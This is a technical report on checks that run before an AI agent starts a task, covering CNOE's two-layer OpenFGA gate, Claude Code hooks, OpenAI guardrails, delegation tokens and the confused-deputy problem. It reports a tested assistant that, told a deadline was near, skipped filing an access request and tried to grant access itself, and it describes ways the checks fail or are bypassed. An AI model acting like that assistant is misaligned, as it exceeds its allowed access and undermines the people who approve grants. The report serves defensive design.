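# Pre-run session gates for AI agents: checking authorisation and context before a task starts

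## Agent runs, sessions and the points where a check can sit

A session gate is a check that runs before an AI agent begins a task. It covers who is asking, which agent they want to start, for what purpose and in which environment, and the run cannot start unless the check succeeds. Computer systems have long used similar checks to decide who may open a file or log in to a server. Checking an agent run is harder because starting an agent sets off a series of actions that nobody has written down in advance.

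In this report, an agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act as well as write. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes tools that work through other systems' APIs (the interfaces through which one program calls another) or, where an old system has no API, through the same screens a person would click on. The model only produces text. Some of that text names a tool and its arguments, and ordinary software reads this request and carries it out. A company can therefore program that software to check a condition before it carries out the request.

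### One release, from request to result

Suppose a company uses a deployment agent to release new versions of its software. An employee types a request to release version 4.2 of the billing service to production, the live systems that customers use.

OpenAI's *Running agents*, part of the documentation for its Agents SDK (a toolkit for building agents), describes the loop in five steps. The software calls the model with the prepared input, then inspects the output. If the model asked for tools, the software executes those calls and repeats the loop. If the model handed the work to a more specialised agent, the software switches to that agent and continues. When the model gives a final answer and asks for no more tools, the software returns the result.

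The release takes five passes through this loop. On the first, the model requests the test results for version 4.2, and the software fetches them and adds them to the model's next input. On the second, it requests the number of the version that is live now, in case the release has to be rolled back. On the third, it instructs the release system to put 4.2 into production, and the release starts to affect customers. On the fourth, it requests the live service's error rate. On the fifth, it makes no request and sends the employee a message that version 4.2 is live and healthy.

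A *tool call* is a single action the agent asks software to carry out. This release had four, and only one changed anything. A *turn* is one input to the agent and everything it does before it replies, so the turn here runs from the employee's message to the closing report. A *run* is one execution of an agent on one task, from start to stop. The run and the turn cover the same work here, and OpenAI's SDK defines them that way. They can differ if, for example, the agent replies by asking which region the employee means and finishes the task in a second turn.

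A *session* is the period over which an agent keeps one set of context and permissions. If the employee comes back an hour later and asks the agent to do the same with the invoicing service, that is a new turn and a new run, but the agent still has the earlier conversation and perhaps the earlier permissions. OpenAI uses the word similarly in the documentation for its hosted agents, where a session keeps an agent's configuration, conversation and saved work over time.

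According to the same documentation, a message to an idle session starts a new turn, but a message to a session that is already working steers the current turn. If the employee adds "skip the tests" halfway through the release, no new turn begins, so a check that runs only at the start of a turn will miss the instruction. OpenAI also warns that a completed turn does not guarantee that every tool succeeded. The release system's log is better evidence that version 4.2 is live than the model's report.

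A run can also pause. If the company wants a person to approve the third tool call, then under OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool. The application can store the run's state and resume it after the approver responds, and OpenAI still counts this as the same run. A run may therefore last seconds, or as long as the approver takes to respond.

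### Who is asking, and what that party may do

*Authentication* establishes who is asking. Digital Government Hub, quoting the US standards body NIST, describes it as a claimant proving possession and control of authenticators tied to an account. Typical authenticators are passwords and hardware keys. Strictly, this proves only that the claimant has the authenticator, so a thief who stole it would also pass.

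*Authorisation* is the decision about whether that party may do what they ask. Confirming that the employee's login is genuine does not settle whether someone from customer support should be releasing billing software.

CNOE's *Feature Specification* (2026), a draft dated 16 May from an open-source project for developer platforms, separates authentication from authorisation in a check that runs before an agent starts. A caller the system cannot identify gets an authentication failure, while an identified caller without permission to use the chosen agent gets an authorisation denial. If the service that makes the decision is down, the caller gets a third response, which marks the problem as an outage and worth retrying. The distinction is also useful for cancelling a run, which requires a login but no fresh permission. An employee who has just lost the right to start the deployment agent can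 therefore still stop a release that is going wrong.

Authorisation runs on facts. NIST's *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (2013), in its draft form, bases the decision on attributes of the subject, the object and the requested operation, and in some cases on conditions in the environment. An agent needs a somewhat longer list, because it acts on someone else's behalf. The *session context* is the set of facts a decision to start depends on:

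- the caller (the employee)
- the agent (this deployment agent, and not some other one with a similar name)
- the delegated authority (what the employee has allowed the agent to do for them)
- the task (release 4.2 of the billing service)
- the environment (the production systems, and the machine the agent itself runs on)
- the policy in force (including, say, a freeze on releases this week)

A *session gate*, put exactly, is a check on session context that must succeed before a run can start.

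Usually one piece of software, the *policy engine*, evaluates the rules and returns a decision, and another, the *enforcement point*, carries it out by starting or refusing the run. NIST's *Glossary* for its guidance on zero trust (security design that never grants trust implicitly) divides the first role in two. The engine makes the decision, a "policy administrator" turns it into commands, and together they form the "policy decision point". This distinction rarely matters for agents, so "policy engine" can refer to both.

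*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) standardises the messages that pass between the decision point and the enforcement point. For the release, the enforcement point would send a subject (the employee), an action (release), a resource (the billing service) and, optionally, a context such as the time of day. A successful evaluation returns true or false, sometimes with reasons. The standard was not written around agents, and its request has only one subject. The release involves both an employee and an agent, so a designer has to decide where the other one goes. The context is optional, so the format does not require facts about the environment.

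When a check cannot reach a decision, a system that *fails closed* refuses to proceed, and one that *fails open* proceeds.

Separating the rule engine from the enforcement point lets the same rules apply to several entry points, such as a chat window and a scheduled overnight job. It also creates a risk that the engine's decisions are never enforced. In AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, the enforcement point is a gateway, a server through which the agent's tool calls pass, and a separate product holds the rules. The gateway has a log-only mode, which AWS sensibly recommends for testing rules on live traffic before enforcing them. If a company forgets to switch modes afterwards, the gateway will log denials but still let the calls through.

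A gateway for infrastructure agents, described in InfoQ, uses separate components to validate the agent's intent, make the policy decision and execute the action. The agent never holds the credentials for the systems it changes, so a deployment agent built that way could request a release but not perform it itself.

### Where a check can sit

A check can sit before the run, when the agent has not yet acted. Under CNOE's draft, a denied request must not create, resume or execute any of the agent's work. A check at this point can use the whole session context, but not the agent's tool calls, because the model has not generated them yet.

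At each turn, a *content filter*, which is a classifier or rule, can check the text going into or coming out of a model. OpenAI calls an automatic check on input an "input guardrail". In its worked example, a second agent decides whether a message to customer support is really a request for help with maths homework. Such a filter can finish before the main agent starts, or run alongside it to save time. If it runs alongside, the main agent may already have done some work when the filter flags the message. That wastes little in customer support, but a deployment agent could already have made a tool call.

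A check at each tool call can inspect the exact action, including the version number and the target. AWS says authorisation at this point should be external and deterministic, and should run before the tool does, however the agent arrived at the call, because people can manipulate prompts. Other text the model reads may override an instruction such as "never release on a Friday", but a check in the gateway does not depend on what the model has read. However, a check on the third call runs after the first two, so it cannot undo what the agent learned from them.

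The output is the last place a check can sit. A filter there can remove a password that the agent copied into its closing report, or withhold the whole report, but it runs after version 4.2 has gone live.

| Point | Known at this point | Still preventable |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Session context: caller, agent, delegated authority, task, environment, policy in force | The whole run, including the first reading of any data |
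| Each turn | The above, plus the text of the new input | Any work on this input, if the check finishes first |
| Each tool call | The above, plus the exact action and its arguments | This action and later ones |
| Output | The answer, and the results of the calls already made | Delivery of the answer |

The middle column lists what a well-connected check could know, and real checks often get less. They also run at fewer points than their names suggest. OpenAI's input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and its output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. If the deployment agent hands part of the release to a database specialist, the specialist starts without an input check of its own. For workflows like this, OpenAI advises putting the validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

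Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a real product with checks at several of these points. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* (the details here are from an edition that covers version 2.1.309) describes *hooks*, which are commands or other handlers that users and administrators define and that Claude Code runs automatically at fixed moments. Anthropic sorts the main ones into three cadences:

- once per session, when it starts and when it ends (`SessionStart`, `SessionEnd`)
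- once per turn, when a prompt arrives and when the model finishes or an error ends the turn (`UserPromptSubmit`, `Stop`, `StopFailure`)
- on every tool call, before and after, with one minor exception (`PreToolUse`, `PostToolUse`)

Hooks receive more information as a session proceeds. At the start, a hook gets an identifier, the working directory, whether the session is new, resumed or forked from an old one, and sometimes the name of the model. When a prompt arrives, it also gets the full text. Before a tool call, it gets the tool's name and arguments, including the literal shell command. The session-start hook cannot block anything, unlike the hooks that run on a prompt and before a tool call, which limits its use as a session gate even though the start of the session would be the natural place for one. None of its documented fields identifies the user either, so a hook that needs the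 caller's identity has to find it elsewhere, for instance in the environment variables it inherits.

Anthropic's example for another hook resembles the billing release. A user can type `/deploy`, a shortcut that Claude Code expands into a longer prompt, and a hook on that expansion can block the command unless an approval file is present. A hook on tool calls alone would miss the typed command, because the tool-call check applies only when the model invokes the skill itself. Tool-call hooks also miss files that the user mentions with an @ sign, because Claude Code by default pastes their contents straight into the prompt. The per-turn hook fires on scheduled tasks and messages from other sessions as well as on prompts from people.

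Three questions matter most for the check before the run. How does it work, and what stops the agent from starting? What should it do when information is missing, for example when the staff directory is down and the billing release is urgent? What does it do that a content filter does not, given that the text "release version 4.2" is the same whoever types it?

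## How a check before the run works, and what lets it stop the run

A check can stop a run only if the software that starts the run waits for the result and acts on it. Some start-up checks in popular agent tools fail to meet one of these conditions. CNOE's draft for its Dynamic Agents meets both and describes each step, so it makes a good first example.

A Dynamic Agent is an agent that CNOE's platform stores as a database record, and administrators can limit who uses it. CNOE warns that without a gate, a user could start an agent before the platform had applied its access rules.

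### One request, step by step

Suppose the company with the billing service runs its deployment agent on this platform, and the employee asks it to deploy version 4.2. The browser sends the request to a web backend, the server behind the chat page. Under CNOE's *Contract*, the request must contain the message and the identifiers of the agent and the conversation. It may also contain optional fields, such as a trace number for debugging.

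The backend has to establish who sent the request. In CNOE's *Data Model* (2026), a caller has a stable identifier, called the subject, and an email address. Access decisions use the subject, and the email address is only for logs and support messages. This is sensible, because companies sometimes give a departed employee's address to a new hire, who would otherwise inherit that employee's permissions.

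The backend also checks that the required fields are present and well formed. If they are not, it returns a validation error and does not start the run. CNOE does not specify whether this check happens before or after the login check, but it has to happen before the next step, which needs the agent's identifier.

Next, the backend sends a query to OpenFGA, an open-source policy engine that stores relationships between people and things. The query has the form `user:<subject> can_use agent:<agent_id>`. OpenFGA returns yes if it holds that relationship or can derive it from others. An administrator might have given access to the employee by name or to the whole release team, in which case OpenFGA derives the employee's access from their team membership.

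According to CNOE's *Phase 0 Research* (2026), CNOE chose this query because the platform already recorded access to agents in this form, so the gate needed no second set of rules. CNOE rejected Keycloak, a login server that can also hold permissions, because whoever requested the feature wanted OpenFGA. It also rejected the platform's older visibility rules because the feature had to work from relationships.

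The query contains only the caller and the agent. The decision doesn't depend on the environment or on the text "release version 4.2", although that text is in the same request. An employee who is allowed to use the deployment agent can therefore start it to release the billing service, delete a test server or do anything else its tools permit. If the company freezes releases for a week, somebody has to remove the relationships for that week or add another check.

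If OpenFGA returns yes, the backend forwards the request to the runtime, the separate service that executes agents. Otherwise, the backend forwards nothing, so the runtime has no record of the attempt.

Under CNOE's *Implementation Plan* (2026), the runtime then repeats the OpenFGA query before it creates any work. The backend can recognise the caller from a browser session, but the runtime needs a validated bearer token, a credential that works for whoever presents it. If the runtime accepted a plain username field instead, anyone who could reach the runtime could enter a colleague's name.

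After the second yes, the runtime creates the run and the model reads the employee's message for the first time. The check can stop the run without relying on the model, because the program's instruction to create the run comes after the check, on the branch that executes only when the result is yes.

### What each caller gets back

CNOE's draft covers four operations. *Start* begins a run and streams the reply as the model generates it. *Invoke* begins a run and returns the reply all at once. *Resume* continues a paused run, and *cancel* stops a run.

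| Outcome | Start | Invoke | Resume | Cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | New run, reply streams | New run, reply arrives whole | Paused run continues | Run stops |
| Unauthenticated | No run; sign in | No run; sign in | Run stays paused; sign in | Run goes on; sign in |
| Unauthorised | No run; contact an administrator | No run; contact an administrator | Run stays paused; contact an administrator | Run stops anyway |
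| Decision service unavailable | No run; try again | No run; try again | Run stays paused; try again | Run stops anyway |

The last two cells in the cancel column differ from their neighbours because cancelling, which requires only a login, sends no query to OpenFGA.

Each refusal includes a machine-readable reason and a suggested action, so a calling program can choose how to respond. For example, a scheduled overnight job can retry after an outage and stop after a denial.

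The response should be less informative when the caller names an agent that does not exist. It must not reveal more than the platform's ordinary lookup does. Otherwise, an employee could guess names and learn from the error messages which restricted agents the company has.

### Resuming and cancelling

A paused run needs another check before it resumes. OpenAI's SDK counts the work after a pause as part of the same run, so a gate that checks only new runs would let that work through. CNOE instead treats resuming as an operation with its own query.

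Suppose the deployment agent pauses on Friday, just before the release, and the employee moves to another team over the weekend. The agent has read some test results and a version number but has not yet done anything that could affect customers, so for them, resuming the run on Monday is no different from starting it. The query also applies to whoever sends the resume request, who may not be the person who started the run. A filter on new messages could miss the resume request, which carries a field of resume data where a start request carries a message.

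CNOE requires a login to cancel a run but drops the permission check, because a gate that wrongly refuses a cancellation lets the agent carry on spending money and changing things when somebody wants to stop it. Wrongly refusing a start does less harm, since the employee only loses some time.

One objection to this is that stopping an agent can do harm. A release that halts between two database changes can leave the billing service worse off than if the release had finished or never started. Another is that CNOE's contract requires the identifiers of the agent and the conversation, but doesn't require the person making the request to have any relationship to either. Unless the platform checks ownership somewhere else, any employee with a login and those two identifiers could stop a colleague's release. This is probably an oversight, since CNOE's user story is about people cancelling their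 own runs.

### Two checks and one policy engine

The second check adds one more call to OpenFGA for each request. The best reason to include it is that a check in the web backend protects only the requests that pass through that backend, and CNOE wants to stop people from starting restricted agents through the browser, through Slack or by calling the service directly.

The second check also helps if a developer adds a backend route and forgets the first check, because the runtime would still refuse the request. CNOE also wants an automated test that flags any protected route missing from the access-control tests.

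CNOE also mentions that an administrator might remove the employee's access after the backend's check but before the runtime's, and the runtime would catch this. But the gap between the two checks is presumably a fraction of a second, so this case alone would be a weak reason for checking twice.

Both checks depend on the same policy engine and stored relationships, so if an administrator adds the wrong person to the release team, OpenFGA returns yes both times. Repeating the check protects against people and software bypassing one of the checks, but not against a wrong answer from OpenFGA.

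### What CNOE shipped

Everything so far comes from a draft specification and its attached plans. The draft's targets, such as denying 100% of unauthorised attempts before any agent work begins, are not field results.

The planned tests are also narrower than the targets. In the task list from CNOE (2026), developers configure OpenFGA to allow one request and deny another for the same agent, then verify that only the allowed request gets through. The expected results in the verification guide from CNOE (2026) follow the same pattern, plus a retryable error when OpenFGA is down. Tests like these can show that the backend and the runtime enforce the policy engine's decisions, but not that the relationships in a real company's policy engine are correct or that no other route to the agent exists.

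The draft names release 0.5.1 as its branch. CNOE's *Release 0.5.1* (2026), which came out on 27 May, leads with access to the document collections that agents and people search, but it also mentions a relevant fix. Different parts of the platform had kept separate records of team membership, and when the records disagreed, some authorised users got a default agent instead of the one they should have had. A gate that decides by team membership would be affected by any such disagreement.

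CNOE's undated operator documentation is better evidence. It describes a two-layer gate as a feature of the platform: the web backend blocks denied callers before it forwards anything, and the runtime repeats the agent check before it looks up the agent. An audit page lists both services' decisions with the exact relationship each one checked, so an administrator can see where a request failed. This suggests that CNOE built the design, but the documentation only describes how the software should behave and doesn't measure how well it works.

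In the operator documentation, unlike in the draft, the backend also checks that the caller may write to the conversation. Owners may write to their private conversations, and for shared ones the platform looks for an explicit relationship in OpenFGA. Without this check, an employee with access to the deployment agent could apparently have named a colleague's conversation and started a run using everything in it. However, CNOE describes the runtime as repeating only the agent check. If that description is complete, a caller who reaches the runtime directly avoids the conversation check.

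The other change is that cancelling a run now requires permission both to use the agent and to write to the conversation. The conversation check makes sense because it keeps strangers from stopping other people's runs. But the agent check brings back the problem the draft was meant to avoid, because an employee who loses access halfway through a release can no longer stop it. If cancelling also fails closed, people could not stop running agents during an OpenFGA outage. The conversation check would have been enough by itself, and it does not need OpenFGA for private conversations.

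### Claude Code: a check that finishes first and cannot refuse

CNOE's two services wait for the check and obey it. Claude Code's session-start hook gets only the waiting.

A hook command reports back to Claude Code through its exit code, a number that every program returns when it ends. Anthropic defines exit code 2 as a request to block whatever triggered the hook. On `UserPromptSubmit`, the hook that runs when a prompt arrives, Claude Code keeps the prompt from the model and shows the user the reason. On `SessionStart`, the same exit code puts an error notice in the user's transcript, where the model does not see it, and the session proceeds.

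Claude Code's session-start hook cannot stop a session, even if it finds that the employee isn't authorised to work on the project. This is easy to get wrong, because Claude Code does wait for the hook. The user can start typing straight away, but the model doesn't respond until the hook finishes, which by default can take up to ten minutes. A test would therefore show the hook running to completion before the model reads anything, just as CNOE's check does.

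A session-start hook can add text to the model's context, such as a note that the company has frozen releases this week. The model may well act on the note, but it is still only advice, and a later instruction could override it.

Another problem affects companies that reach their policy engine through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. Claude Code lets a session-start hook call an MCP tool, but the session's MCP servers are not yet available to hooks at launch. Claude Code therefore skips the hook, notes this in its debug log and continues without running the check. Anthropic advises using a command hook for anything a session needs at launch.

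Anthropic's documentation doesn't make clear whether a `SessionStart` hook can stop the run by setting the `continue` field to false. Setting this field to false stops all processing after the hook runs. Every event accepts the field, but some ignore it. The description of `SessionStart` doesn't mention ignoring the field, but it does rule out any blocking or decision control. A company that wants to rely on the field for this event should test it on the version it uses.

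The prompt hook is the better place for a gate. Blocking a prompt leaves the session open, but an open session does nothing without a prompt, so the hook can still stop the run. The hook also acts before Claude Code expands custom commands such as `/deploy staging`, which may contain shell commands that run during expansion. If the hook blocks the typed line, those shell commands do not run either.

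The prompt hook runs on every prompt, so a slow policy engine delays every turn. Because a stuck hook stalls the session, Anthropic cuts the default time limit for this hook from ten minutes to 30 seconds. The script's author also has to use the right exit code. A script that finds the employee unauthorised but exits with 1, the usual Unix code for failure, does not block the prompt. By default, neither does a script that crashes.

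A gate also has to stay in place, but a user can delete a hook from their own settings file or switch off ordinary hooks for a single run with a command-line option. Neither works on hooks that an administrator sets in Anthropic's managed settings, which apply across an organisation, so a company that wants to enforce the check should put the hook there.

### OpenAI's Agents SDK: a check that can finish too late

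An input guardrail in OpenAI's Agents SDK can stop a run. OpenAI's *Guardrails* describes it as a function that receives the same input as the agent and returns a result with a true-or-false field called a tripwire. If the field is true, the SDK raises an error and halts execution. The function also receives a context object from the application, so a developer could make it a session gate by having it look up the caller's permissions and ignore the input text.

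An input guardrail can finish before the agent starts (blocking mode) or run alongside it (parallel mode), depending on the `runInParallel` setting. This setting is true by default, so the agent can start before the check finishes.

If each pass through the agent's loop takes one second and the guardrail takes four, the agent in the billing release example has the test results after one second and the current version number after two. During the third second, it tells the release system to put version 4.2 into production. The guardrail trips a second later and the SDK halts the run, but customers are already getting the new version, and halting does not undo the release.

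The GitHub user rach (2025) raised this problem in *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete*, posted in March 2025, when the SDK was at version 0.0.7. In the example, an agent manages files and has a guardrail against deleting them. Because the agent and the guardrail started together, the agent could delete a file before the guardrail finished its check. The proposed change made the agent's first step wait for the check to finish.

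A maintainer closed the proposal on 1 April, replying that the behaviour was intended and documented. Anyone who wanted the check to come first, the maintainer said, could write ordinary Python that runs the check and calls the SDK only if it passes. This workaround has the same structure as CNOE's gate, because in both the code that starts the agent runs only after the check passes. A later change to the SDK's defaults would also be unlikely to break it.

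When rach asked why the SDK worked this way, the maintainer gave latency as the reason. If the guardrail passes, as it usually will, the agent has already made progress. This argument is stronger for short runs. If the guardrail takes *g* seconds and the agent takes *a*, a permitted run takes *g* + *a* seconds in blocking mode and the longer of the two in parallel mode, so parallel mode saves the shorter of the two. With a one-second guardrail, parallel mode cuts the wait for a two-second chat reply from three seconds to two, and the wait for a five-minute release from 301 seconds to 300.

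Saving that second lets the agent act for up to *g* seconds in every run that the guardrail later refuses. This is a bad trade for an agent that runs for minutes and can change production systems, though it may be a fair one for a chatbot that can only talk.

OpenAI later made parallel execution optional. A contributor's pull request, number 1986, added a `run_in_parallel` parameter to input guardrails, and the change shipped in version 0.6.0 of the Python package, according to the release notes on NewReleases, a site that tracks software releases. Parallel remained the default. OpenAI's current guide recommends blocking mode when the cost or risk of starting the main agent is too high. The guide's worked example, a homework filter for a customer support agent, uses blocking mode, but developers who write a guardrail from scratch have to set the parameter themselves to get this safer behaviour.

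Parallel mode needed at least one further fix. NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1* lists a change that stops the SDK from executing tools in a streamed run after it has detected that an input guardrail tripped. The wording implies that earlier versions could keep running tools after that point. Blocking mode avoids this kind of bug because no tools are running when the guardrail returns its result.

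### Callbacks in Google's and LangChain's toolkits

In their 2025 versions, two other toolkits for building agents, Google's Agent Development Kit and LangChain, let developers supply a callback, a function that the toolkit called before the agent ran and that could cancel the run. In Google's kit, if a `before_agent_callback` function returned a reply, the kit skipped the agent and used that reply instead. In LangChain 1.0, a `before_agent` function could return an instruction to jump straight to the end of the run.

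Both toolkits ran the agent if the check function returned nothing. If a developer forgot to return the check's result, the agent would therefore have run even when the check had decided to stop it. Later versions may behave differently, so it is worth testing a denial as well as an approval before relying on either toolkit.

### When one agent starts another

Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, even in blocking mode. The database specialist's own guardrail would run only if the employee started that agent directly.

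OpenAI's remedy, a check next to the tool, does not cover every tool. The SDK's tool guardrails work on function tools, which developers define themselves, but not on the tools OpenAI hosts or the built-in tools for running shell commands, controlling a computer and editing files. Neither an input guardrail nor a tool guardrail would check a database specialist that works through the built-in shell, although the developer could still require a person to approve each command.

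Claude Code has a similar weakness. Its `SubagentStart` hook runs when one agent starts another, but cannot block the new agent. If the hook exits with code 2, Claude Code shows the user an error and the subagent proceeds. To stop a subagent, a company has to use the hook that runs before tool calls, which can block the model's call to the `Agent` tool that starts the subagent.

CNOE's draft does not cover one agent handing work to another. Its definition of a caller includes services as well as people, so the deployment agent could presumably send a start request for the database specialist and go through both checks. The draft does not specify whether the subject of the OpenFGA query should then be the employee or the deployment agent.

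## Whose authority the run carries

When the deployment agent asks for a database specialist, a gate whose query accepts only one subject must leave out either the employee or the agent. If the query names only the agent, it omits the employee whose permissions ought to limit the work, and if it names only the employee, it hides the fact that a program made the request.

Apart from the machine and the network, a gate needs four facts: who is asking, which agent will act, on whose behalf, and for what task. The requester can differ from the person the agent acts for, as when another agent or a timer starts the run. In the billing release, the employee fills both roles, which makes the two facts easy to confuse.

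Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* covers scheduled agents that run inside GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. As of November 2026, GitHub attributes a scheduled run to a user of the repository (a project's store of code), usually whoever last changed the schedule. A developer who moves a nightly job from two o'clock to three can therefore be recorded as responsible for it without having requested the work. Claude Code's integration uses this attribution only to check that the user is not a bot. It skips its usual check on the user's permissions because no user caused the event. A company that schedules agents would do better to record an owner for each job.

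### Delegation and impersonation

*Delegation* means giving another party some of one's authority to use on one's behalf. The IETF's *RFC 8693*, an internet standard for exchanging one access token for another, distinguishes delegation from impersonation. If the deployment agent impersonates the employee, the release system cannot tell the agent from the employee, whereas under delegation the agent keeps its own identity and acts as the employee's representative.

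*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) recommends delegation for agents. It is a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which writes login standards. Under delegation, the access token contains two identities, the user's and the agent's. The release system's log can then show that this agent released version 4.2 for this employee, and if the agent is faulty, the company can block it without locking the employee out.

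South distinguishes authenticating the agent's software from authenticating the user, and adds that the system must also capture the user's intent to delegate specific permissions. For example, an employee who signed in this morning has not thereby agreed to let an agent release billing software.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposal for what such a token should contain, requires the identifier of whoever most recently delegated authority. It recommends a statement of purpose, which for the release might be "release version 4.2 of the billing service". The fields for the agent's constraints and the full chain of delegations are optional. The purpose is useful to an auditor, but it is plain text, and a program has to interpret it before refusing anything based on it. The constraints field, which can hold time limits and resource restrictions, is probably more useful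 to a gate.

Developers have not yet agreed on a standard format for delegation. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (January 2025) proposed building delegation tokens on existing login standards. More than a year later, *AI Identity* (2026) reported that a NIST project and industry guidance both listed the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as a gap blocking adoption by large companies.

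With such a chain, the database specialist's start request could list the employee, the deployment agent and the specialist. South argues that each handover should also narrow the permissions. The deployment agent can ask a central server for a weaker token, which keeps policy in one place but takes time. Or it can use a token format such as Macaroons, which lets the holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. Either way, the specialist might get permission to change the billing database but not to release anything.

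### The confused deputy

An agent usually has its own privileges, plus any that a user delegates to it. This creates the *confused deputy* problem, in which somebody steers a program into using its privileges for a person who lacks them.

The term "confused deputy" comes from the programmer Norm Hardy, whose paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to that directory. The company kept its billing records there too. Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission to write there and allowed it, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

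No component malfunctioned. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence to write in the directory, and no way to specify which one to use. The company added a system call for switching between the two. That would have stopped this user, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and not all authority concerned files.

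Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a thing and permit the holder to use it. Under that design, the user passes the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user who cannot write to the billing file has no capability for it to pass. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved that capability systems differ fundamentally from ordinary access control.

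The compiler accepted a file name from the user in one place, whereas an agent can pick up instructions from any text it reads. An agent can also misuse its privileges without an attacker. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product developer Vivek Vuppala describes testing an assistant whose job was to file requests for access. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself.

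Vuppala warns against giving such an assistant a shared administrator account, even though that is the quickest way to make a demonstration work. With that account, the grant would succeed, but the log would contain only the account's name, not that of the person who wanted access.

### Three ways to set the run's permissions

Suppose version 4.2 of the billing service also needs a change to the billing database. Let *A* be the agent's own permissions, *U* the employee's, and *T* those the task needs.

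| Permission | Agent (*A*) | Employee (*U*) | Task (*T*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the billing test results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Release the billing service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete billing test servers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Release the invoicing service | Yes | No | No |
| Open the employee's payslip | No | Yes | No |
| Change the billing database | Yes | No | Yes |

If the run carries *A*, the employee can have the agent release the invoicing service, which the employee is not allowed to do alone. Everyone who can start the agent effectively has all five of its permissions, and the agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler.

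If the run carries *U*, the employee gains no new access, but the agent can open the employee's payslip, which has nothing to do with the release. A misleading sentence in a test report could prompt it to do so. The problem is worse with callers who have more access, because an agent started by a system administrator would have the administrator's access even for a small job.

The third rule gives the run only the permissions that appear in all three sets, *A* ∩ *U* ∩ *T*. Here that leaves reading the test results and releasing the billing service. The employee and the agent are both allowed to delete test servers, but the run cannot, because the task does not require deleting them.

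Oracle built a similar prototype, the Intent Authorization Engine. In Oracle's example, a user who may read and delete files asks an agent for this month's sales report. The prototype lets the agent read the report but not delete it, because the user did not ask for that. It also blocks access to another team's report, which might fit the wording of the request, because company policy forbids it. The prototype checks each action as it comes up. The example illustrates the design but does not measure how often the checks are right.

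The billing release also fails the third rule. The task needs a database change that the employee is not allowed to make, so *T* is not a subset of *A* ∩ *U*. A gate can detect this before the run starts, rather than halfway through the release. A database administrator could then delegate that one permission for this run, or the agent could look for another way to do the job.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) recommends that an agent look for a plan that fits within its existing grant, and ask for more only if no such plan exists. For example, an agent that has to write a report from company records could process the approved records locally or send a larger dataset to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the second plan may be necessary for that plan without being necessary for the report. *T* therefore depends on the plan, and the agent often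 has no plan until it has explored, so Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising some limited exploration first.

To turn "release version 4.2" into a list of permissions, *T*, an administrator can write a fixed list for each kind of task, which is reliable but inflexible, or a model can propose one. The proposal may be wrong, but the intersection limits the damage. A list that is too short only stops the job from finishing, and a list that is too long cannot give the run any permission that the employee or the agent lacks, because *A* ∩ *U* ∩ *T* never exceeds *A* ∩ *U*.

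The intersection can also be too strict. Hardy's users presumably had no right to write to the statistics file either, so applying this rule to the compiler would have protected the billing records but also stopped it from recording statistics. A deployment agent has the same problem if it must write to an audit log that employees cannot edit. The simplest solution is for the software around the agent to write the log with its own credentials, so the run never needs that permission.

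The result also has to reach the systems the agent uses. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the software then issues a credential that the mail service would accept for any message to anyone. Similarly, a gate could correctly determine that the run may release only the billing service, then hand it a token for releases of every kind.

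A set of permissions also does not include quantities. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, an agent is allowed to buy one item and delegates the purchase to two others, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user gets two items. The agents need a shared record of how much of the limit they have used.

### When other people can read the answer

The intersection rule assumes that the results go back to the person who asked. South gives the example of a chief financial officer (CFO) whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The agent uses the CFO's permissions, so it may post salaries that the other members of the channel are not allowed to see.

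Using the caller's permissions would help when a junior analyst asks the question, but not when the CFO does. The CFO is allowed to read the salaries, so the agent is too, and the task may need them. The analyst would still see the answer.

Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, proposes also intersecting the permissions of everyone who will see the output. If a CFO who may read the total budget and the salaries shares a channel with an analyst who may read only the total budget, the agent may use only the total budget in that channel. Kolhe wants the software to determine these shared permissions before the agent retrieves anything, so that the agent's token cannot fetch the salaries. This is safer than filtering the answer, because a filter would have to recognise a salary however the agent phrased it.

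Kolhe leads product strategy for AI agents at Okta, which sells identity software, so he has a commercial interest in this design. He supports it with four serious vulnerabilities from 2025, in products from Anthropic, Microsoft, ServiceNow and Salesforce. They are weaker evidence than he suggests, because in three of them the data went to an attacker's address rather than to a colleague in the channel. Checking the channel's members would not have helped unless the software had also treated every outside address as a recipient.

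The rule also has practical drawbacks. If a contractor who isn't allowed to read either figure joins the channel, the intersection becomes empty and the agent can't answer even the question about the total budget. In a company-wide channel, the agent could use only what every employee is allowed to read. Replying to the CFO privately would often be better. Someone who joins next month may also be able to scroll back to an answer the agent gave when the channel was smaller.

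The audience's permissions should limit only what the agent discloses. If the employee starts the billing release from a shared channel, the analyst's lack of permission to release software should not block it. South says that agents have no standard way to work out which permissions a channel's members share, and that existing fine-grained systems can do it only with added complexity.

### Which facts count as evidence

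The other vulnerability on Kolhe's list was that ServiceNow's platform did not reliably verify who was making a request. By his account, it accepted a person's email address and a secret hard-coded in the product as proof of identity, so somebody who knew an administrator's email address could act as that administrator. Even if the permissions were correct, the platform applied them to the wrong person.

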